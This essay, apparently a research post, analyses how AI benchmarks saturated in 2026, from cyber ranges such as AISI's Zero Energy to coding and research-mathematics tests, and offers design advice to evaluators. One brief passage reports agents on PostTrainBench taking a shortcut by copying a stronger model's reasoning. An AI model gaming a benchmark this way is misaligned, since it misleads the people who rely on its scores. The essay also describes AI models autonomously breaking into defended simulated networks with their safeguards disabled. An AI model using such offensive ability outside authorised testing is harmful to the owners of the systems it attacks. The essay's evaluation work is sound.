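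In 2026, models outgrew many public tests of hacking ability. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that older benchmarks used isolated tasks, such as staged hacking challenges, while models like Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could work through longer attacks. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, relays a claim by David Slater, a founder of the security company Armadin, that his firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater sells AI that attacks systems to test them, so he has reason to call existing tests useless, but the other evidence also suggests that models have outgrown them. US agencies were then working toward a 1 August deadline for a classified process to test leading models.

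The comparison of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview shows how an easy benchmark can mislead people. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* finds that the version of Mythos Preview released in April was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Some observers concluded that the two models were about equally good at hacking, partly because some results came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. But many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were also close to saturated, so they couldn't have shown the difference.

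AISI responded to this pace by building harder cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April it had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences, and its designers did not plant a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is right for measuring what a model could do, but the results don't describe the versions the public uses.

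*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) presents this as the defeat of a test. Zero Energy did fail as a way to rank models, since it can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a better hacker than GPT-6 Astra. It largely worked as a safety test, because it showed that a new model could break into a better-defended network without human help. But it gave no warning, since OpenAI's models went straight from never succeeding to always succeeding.

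The series of ranges did give the institute a warning. When Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the institute learned, nearly eight months ahead, that better-defended networks might be next. A series of tests at known levels of defence gives better warning than a single very hard test. So do scores for partial progress, which can show a model getting further into a network before it reaches the end.

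Evaluators also have to interpret failures carefully. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be about 26%, and a real attacker can keep trying. To rule out a dangerous ability, evaluators need to test the model many times, with good software around it, on a task no harder than the attack people fear.

### Saturated on the day of release

Greg Burnham argues that even a test saturated on release is informative. This is true when the tasks matter in themselves. For example, it is useful to know that a model can rebuild a large program, as MirrorCode tests, or break into a defended network. His argument is weaker for a test whose designers chose the questions mainly because older models failed them, since a perfect score shows little more than that newer models don't. A saturated test also doesn't help people who need to tell the newest models apart.

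How much people learn from a result also depends on what they expected. If everyone is sure that models will fail, they learn almost nothing from a launch score of zero, though they would learn a lot from a success. By that standard, the most informative test is one whose result its designers can't predict.

Burnham advises finding out early whether models can already do the task. He would start by manually giving a coding agent one example to see how far it gets, then publish a small set of problems from the harder end of the planned range as a "trial balloon" while building the rest. If a model solves them, the designers have learned something about AI and can move on before spending the full budget. His rule of thumb is that a benchmark is possible if someone who wants an AI system to do a task can't get it to work after half a day of trying.

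Smaller and faster benchmarks also make the forecast easier. With three months of preparation and one year of use, a designer has to forecast 15 months ahead instead of 30. Tasks then need to be about four times longer than the current horizon if it doubles every seven months, and about 13 times longer if it doubles every four. These two estimates differ by a factor of three, compared with nine for the 30-month plan.

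## Which kinds of task leave room above the best current models?

In May 2026, Greg Burnham described in Epoch AI's newsletter the recipe behind most reasoning tests. The tasks are text only, they take an expert several hours at most, a program can easily grade the answers, and human experts still do better than AI. He considers the recipe obsolete and advises designers to drop at least one of the four features. Dropping any of them requires more time or money, but some of the resulting designs depend less on a single correct guess about difficulty.

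Giving up "text only" is the easiest option. Epoch AI's staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%, and people can probably do this in well under half an hour. Burnham thinks one person can still make an interesting test of this kind in a week. But if models gain three units of log-odds a year, they will go from 40% to 90% in about ten months. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which he tentatively puts in the same category, have lost most of their headroom.

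### Programs of any size

In MirrorCode, a model rebuilds a program from its documentation and a runnable copy. The benchmark does not keep its tasks short. Tom Adamczewski wanted a kind of task that he could make harder without changing the setup. The program can have ten lines or, like the Linux kernel, tens of millions. If models can rebuild the largest programs in the set, a designer can add larger ones.

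Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes the version of the benchmark that Epoch AI and METR released in June 2026. It has 25 programs, from Unix utilities to programming language interpreters. A model solves a task only if its program's output exactly matches the original's on every test. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI hides about a third of them so that a model can't pass with a table of stored answers.

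Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that models solved "a lot" of the early tasks before the release, without giving a number. The launch score gives a rough idea. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, although every model failed the most complex tasks. The leading score is far above the 10% that Press recommends as an upper limit.

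Adamczewski warned against setting the bar too low because the tasks, despite their size, were easier than he expected.

MirrorCode may still be useful for a long time because its programs vary widely in size. Its makers estimated that leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). If that figure and the 56% refer to the same set of programs, the best score rose by 1.1 units of log-odds in a year, about a third of the pace on benchmarks that started near zero. At that rate, the best score would take nearly two more years to reach 90%. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but scores should rise gradually like this when a benchmark mixes short and long tasks.

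Making the test harder has already made scores less comparable. Epoch AI's leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages. It allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, while most attempts in the original paper had 1 billion tokens and no time limit. Epoch AI therefore warns against comparing its scores with the paper's.

The large programs are also expensive to test. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. On one of the largest tasks, a single attempt lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. That range is too wide for a designer to say with much confidence how many weeks of human work a larger program would add.

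The strict scoring rule understates what models can do. Epoch AI considers the best versions of gotree nearly perfect, but they don't count as full solutions because they passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

Contamination could have the opposite effect, because the original programs are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results. MirrorCode also covers only work that someone has specified exactly, so it doesn't test deciding what a program should do, which is a large part of software engineering.

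### Problems nobody has solved

A designer can also drop the requirement that human experts can do the task. In early 2026 Epoch AI released a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a computer can grade these problems without a known answer because each asks for something that is hard to find but fairly easy to check. One asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23. No known technique could produce one, but a program can quickly check any candidate.

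The mathematicians who contributed the problems guessed how long each would take the person best placed to solve it. They guessed one to four weeks for the easiest problem and three to ten years for the hardest, but warned that these numbers might be no better than noise. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think solved easier variants whose answers were known. On the real problems, they sometimes identified the question as open and stopped trying to solve it.

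On 1 May 2026, the benchmark's official index showed at most one problem solved by AI, according to the result of Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced the first solution, and the change log in Epoch AI's *Open Problems* records two more from August:

| Problem | Who solved it | How Epoch AI counted it |
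|---|---|---|
| A conjecture about hypergraphs | GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted by Kevin Barreto and Liam Price | Solved by AI; removed in July as not notable enough |
| Polynomial for the group M23 | Huang and colleagues, working with AI | Solved by humans, at first |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Three people and Claude | Solved by AI, provisionally |

In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and moved several problems into that category. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions in any analysis that has to choose between human and AI.

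Another problem in the set amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the claim that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* had mentioned this problem as an example of one where mathematicians had no clear consensus on whether a solution existed. On 4 December, about four months after Epoch AI expanded the set to 50 problems, OpenAI published its model's disproof of the conjecture, as 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) reported.

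Problems beyond human ability can therefore be solved within months too, and nobody knows the highest possible score on this benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that its programs could accept. In a set of 50, that is at least 5 problems and probably fewer than 20. If AI stops solving new ones, observers won't know whether models have reached their limit or only impossible problems remain.

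The benchmark also can't rank models, though it can show that AI has solved a problem of a certain importance. Once someone publishes a solution, later models can look it up, so Epoch AI retires the problem and doesn't report percentage scores.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, released in September 2026, is an attempt to score models comparably on unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the questions Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must write its proof or disproof in the proof-checking language Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

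The budget had a large effect on that score. In further attempts with more money and different setups, Astra solved three more problems, for between $363 and $1,384 per solution. That brought the total to five out of 68, or 7%, which is about one unit of log-odds above the official score and equals about four months of progress at three units a year. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

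The Lean requirement makes the test harder in ways that have little to do with finding mathematical ideas. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the written proof could cite.

A score of 3% under these conditions is weak evidence of what AI can do with more resources. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November, less than three months after the benchmark's release, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis.

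Unlike such announcements, a fixed list shows how many problems the models tried. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, argue that individual successes "fall short of a systematic study" because nobody outside the companies knows this number. OpenAI did provide it for its mass release of mathematics in October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the release covered 372 of about 4,000 problems the model had attempted, and that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 6% of all the problems attempted, which is close to Astra's result with the larger budgets, though the problems and conditions were too different for a direct comparison.

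### Scores without a maximum

Burnham puts optimisation tasks in the same category, because models can keep improving after they pass any baseline people set. Of his three examples, AlgoTune measures how much AI can speed up numerical programs, ALE-Bench measures how well it can program constraint-solving engines, and PostTrainBench measures how effectively it can train other models. The human baseline on PostTrainBench is 51.1%, the average score of the small models as trained by their own developers. Burnham sees no reason for AI to stop at that score.

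Tests like AlgoTune score a model by how much faster it makes a program. A model that cuts the running time from 60 seconds to 20 has made the program three times as fast. If a later model cuts it to 10 seconds, the speed-up is six times, and the test can measure that improvement even if its designer didn't know 10 seconds was possible.

These tasks can still saturate without anyone noticing. Suppose no program could do the job in less than 9 seconds, a speed-up of 6.7 times, but nobody knew about this limit. Two strong models that reached 9.1 and 9.2 seconds would look tied, and an observer might conclude that AI had stopped improving. Theoretical maximums could be calculated for RE-Bench's tasks, but this isn't possible for most practical problems.

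How a designer combines task scores also matters more when the scores have no upper limit. Suppose a model makes one program 100 times as fast and leaves nine others unchanged. Its average speed-up is 10.9 times with the ordinary mean and 1.6 times with the geometric mean. A single lucky find could therefore decide the ranking if the designer uses the ordinary mean.

Tasks with no maximum score still allow shortcuts. On PostTrainBench, the two best agents that Goel looked at mostly copied the reasoning of a stronger model. Burnham favors these tasks because people will always care about using resources well. That is true, but a benchmark's score also has to keep reflecting the ability the benchmark is named for, and having no maximum doesn't ensure that.

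### Replacing the questions

Another approach is to accept that the questions will become too easy and plan to replace them. Dynabench, which Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, was an early attempt. People used a web page to write questions that a current language model got wrong, researchers trained better models on those questions, and the next round began. Because the questions were replaced as models improved, Dynabench's makers didn't have to forecast far ahead. But each round's questions were new and written to be hard for a particular model, so a score of 60% in the third round could indicate lower, higher or equal ability compared with 60% in the first.

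Live question sets, such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, add recent questions that models are unlikely to have seen in training. This reduces contamination, but the test gets harder only if the designers also add harder questions. In the survey by Akhtar and colleagues, the top models were practically tied on LiveBench despite its regular updates.

Many designers now publish numbered versions instead. The results of Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) show what a harder version can do, because the company tested the same six models on the old and new versions of its coding benchmark. The last column is calculated from the scores:

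| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 0.4 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 0.9 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 1.0 |

The new version separates the models much better. Their scores spanned 7.6 points on the old version and 21.6 on the new one.

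FrontierCode's new tasks set the leading models back much less. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading is stricter, yet Opus 5.5 lost less than 0.4 units of log-odds, or about six weeks of progress at three units a year. This estimate is rough because FrontierCode gives partial credit, while the S-curve was designed for answers that are either right or wrong. Still, a designer who nearly doubles the size of the tasks shouldn't assume that this will leave room above the best models for another year.

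The table also shows why we can't convert old scores into new ones by subtracting a fixed amount, since SWE-2 came third on the old version and last on the new one. The new tasks may measure ability better, or some models may have been better prepared for the old ones, but we can't tell which from the scores alone. Running several models on both versions, as Cognition did, at least shows how much the results differ.

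Other new versions have restored some headroom. Snorkel AI lists a best score of 42.7% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 44.3% on OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 long computer tasks. The best score on the original OSWorld was 72.6% at the end of 2025. But new versions now follow one another quickly, and by late October Cognition was comparing models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A buyer may have to combine results from three different tests to see how much AI has improved in two years.

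### Letting people judge

Burnham's remaining option is to give up easy grading. His favourite example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google submitted its model's proofs anonymously, and the official judges marked them the same way as the students' work. Two judges marked each solution using detailed rubrics, which they could refine when unexpected arguments came up. Google's model earned a gold medal. The contest's organisers had developed this process over decades, so nobody had to build a grading system for AI.

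Using human judges allows a wider choice of tasks, but it doesn't make the tasks hard. Although the Olympiad's problems are difficult for gifted school students, they leave little room to measure improvement beyond a model that wins gold.

In First Proof, people judge AI solutions to research mathematics problems, and each batch uses new problems. For the third batch, in October 2026, thirty experts met for two days to grade five AI systems on ten problems, which took about 60 days of expert time for at most 50 solutions. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil, a system academics built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems. Astra alone solved seven, and the system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none.

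The batch was nearly saturated on correctness from the start, since every problem was solved by at least one system. The human judges found more room for improvement in citations and writing. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average scores for their writing. A program that checks only whether a proof is correct would not have detected either weakness.

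ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch, at a lower cost. That probably reflects some real improvement, but with ten new problems each time, two extra solutions could also come from luck or an easier batch. Running an older system on each new batch would help the organisers tell these explanations apart.

Judging gets harder as models improve. Burnham said on the podcast that the early failures on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, were dramatic. In one test case, the first author asked a model to draw the Superman logo and got an unrecognisable blob, which almost any judge can reject. Once models produce acceptable work on 41% of projects, more decisions will be close, and disagreement between judges will start to limit what the scores can show.

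Burnham would extend the Olympiad's approach to other places where people already judge one another's work, such as scientific conferences, law reviews and short-story contests. Adamczewski suggests that AI companies could pay reviewers to spend 5% or 10% of their reviewing time on papers written by AI. Some fields already have too few reviewers, so AI submissions could make the shortage worse unless the money attracts more reviewers.

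### Trying a small set first

Burnham's advice to release a few hard examples before building the full benchmark fits the history of Open Problems. Epoch AI included 14 problems in the pilot and added two in February. By the end of July it had removed four of the 16, two because they weren't important enough and two because their checking programs couldn't reliably identify correct solutions.

One of those two problems was to find a method for deciding whether a single crossing change can untie a knot. Epoch AI had used it in the pilot announcement to illustrate a "breakthrough", the highest level of importance. Epoch AI found these faults before or while it expanded the set to 50 problems, whereas it discovered the extent of the errors in the original FrontierMath a year and a half after launch.

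A trial is better at revealing that a test is too easy than at confirming that it is hard enough. Suppose a designer publishes ten problems and a model tries each one once. If the model can solve 30% of such problems, there is a 97% chance that it will solve at least one of the ten. If it can solve only 5%, there is a 60% chance that it will solve none, so the trial can easily miss a success rate that matters to a designer who wants scores to start near zero.

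Early release also lets developers see what kind of task is coming and start training for it. For tests of general reasoning, Burnham prefers tasks that stay fairly secret and don't attract much attention. He thinks developers optimised for ARC-AGI to some extent because it became so prominent. A designer can reduce this risk by publishing only the trial problems.

Adamczewski traces the usual all-at-once release of benchmarks to their origins in academia, where researchers work in private for months and then publish a polished paper. He would like benchmarks to improve gradually, more like open-source software. Burnham suggests holding a contest every four months or so on things that AI obviously can't do yet. He expects a jump in ability roughly every 18 months, so the models would fail most of these contests, but one would reveal the next jump soon after it happened.

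### Money, months and help from AI

The old recipe produced tests that were cheap to run, and most of its replacements are not:

| Test | What one run involves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode, gotree | One program, 14 hours | $251 |
| MirrorCode, one of the largest tasks | One program, 19 days | $2,600 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 problems, one attempt each | about $20,000 |
| First Proof, Astra alone | Ten problems | $36, plus judges |
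| First Proof, ProofCouncil | Ten problems | $1,888, plus judges |

These figures leave out the cost of building the tests. For Open Problems, the main expense is paying mathematicians to write the problems and the programs that check solutions. Epoch AI covers part of this by selling access to the programs, and as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. Buyers must report any success, but a developer with access can test its models far more often than rivals without it.

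How long a benchmark takes to build depends on how much its designers can reuse. Open Problems took roughly half a year to grow from its pilot to 50 problems. MirrorCode was first announced in April, after months of development, and fully released in June. First Proof's next batch is planned for January 2027, three months after the last one.

AI already does much of the programming. For Epoch AI's benchmark of chess puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code while Burnham looked at the results and explained what the puzzles lacked. For FrontierMath Erdős, AI translated 18 of the 68 problems into Lean, and translations of the other 50 already existed. Adamczewski's guess that AI doubles the speed of his own work is uncertain, and he points out that METR has found people to be bad at estimating such speed-ups.

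Choosing tasks is harder to hand over to AI, as Burnham found with Open Problems. Adamczewski also found that AI was poor at picking programs for MirrorCode. Its suggestions improved with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and a long list of mediocre ideas was still useful to choose from. Burnham expects that AI will be able to build a whole benchmark from a short request in six months to three years, probably closer to three. Until then, a designer in a hurry can save the most time by choosing from tasks that other people have already collected, such as the Erdős problems Bloom collected.
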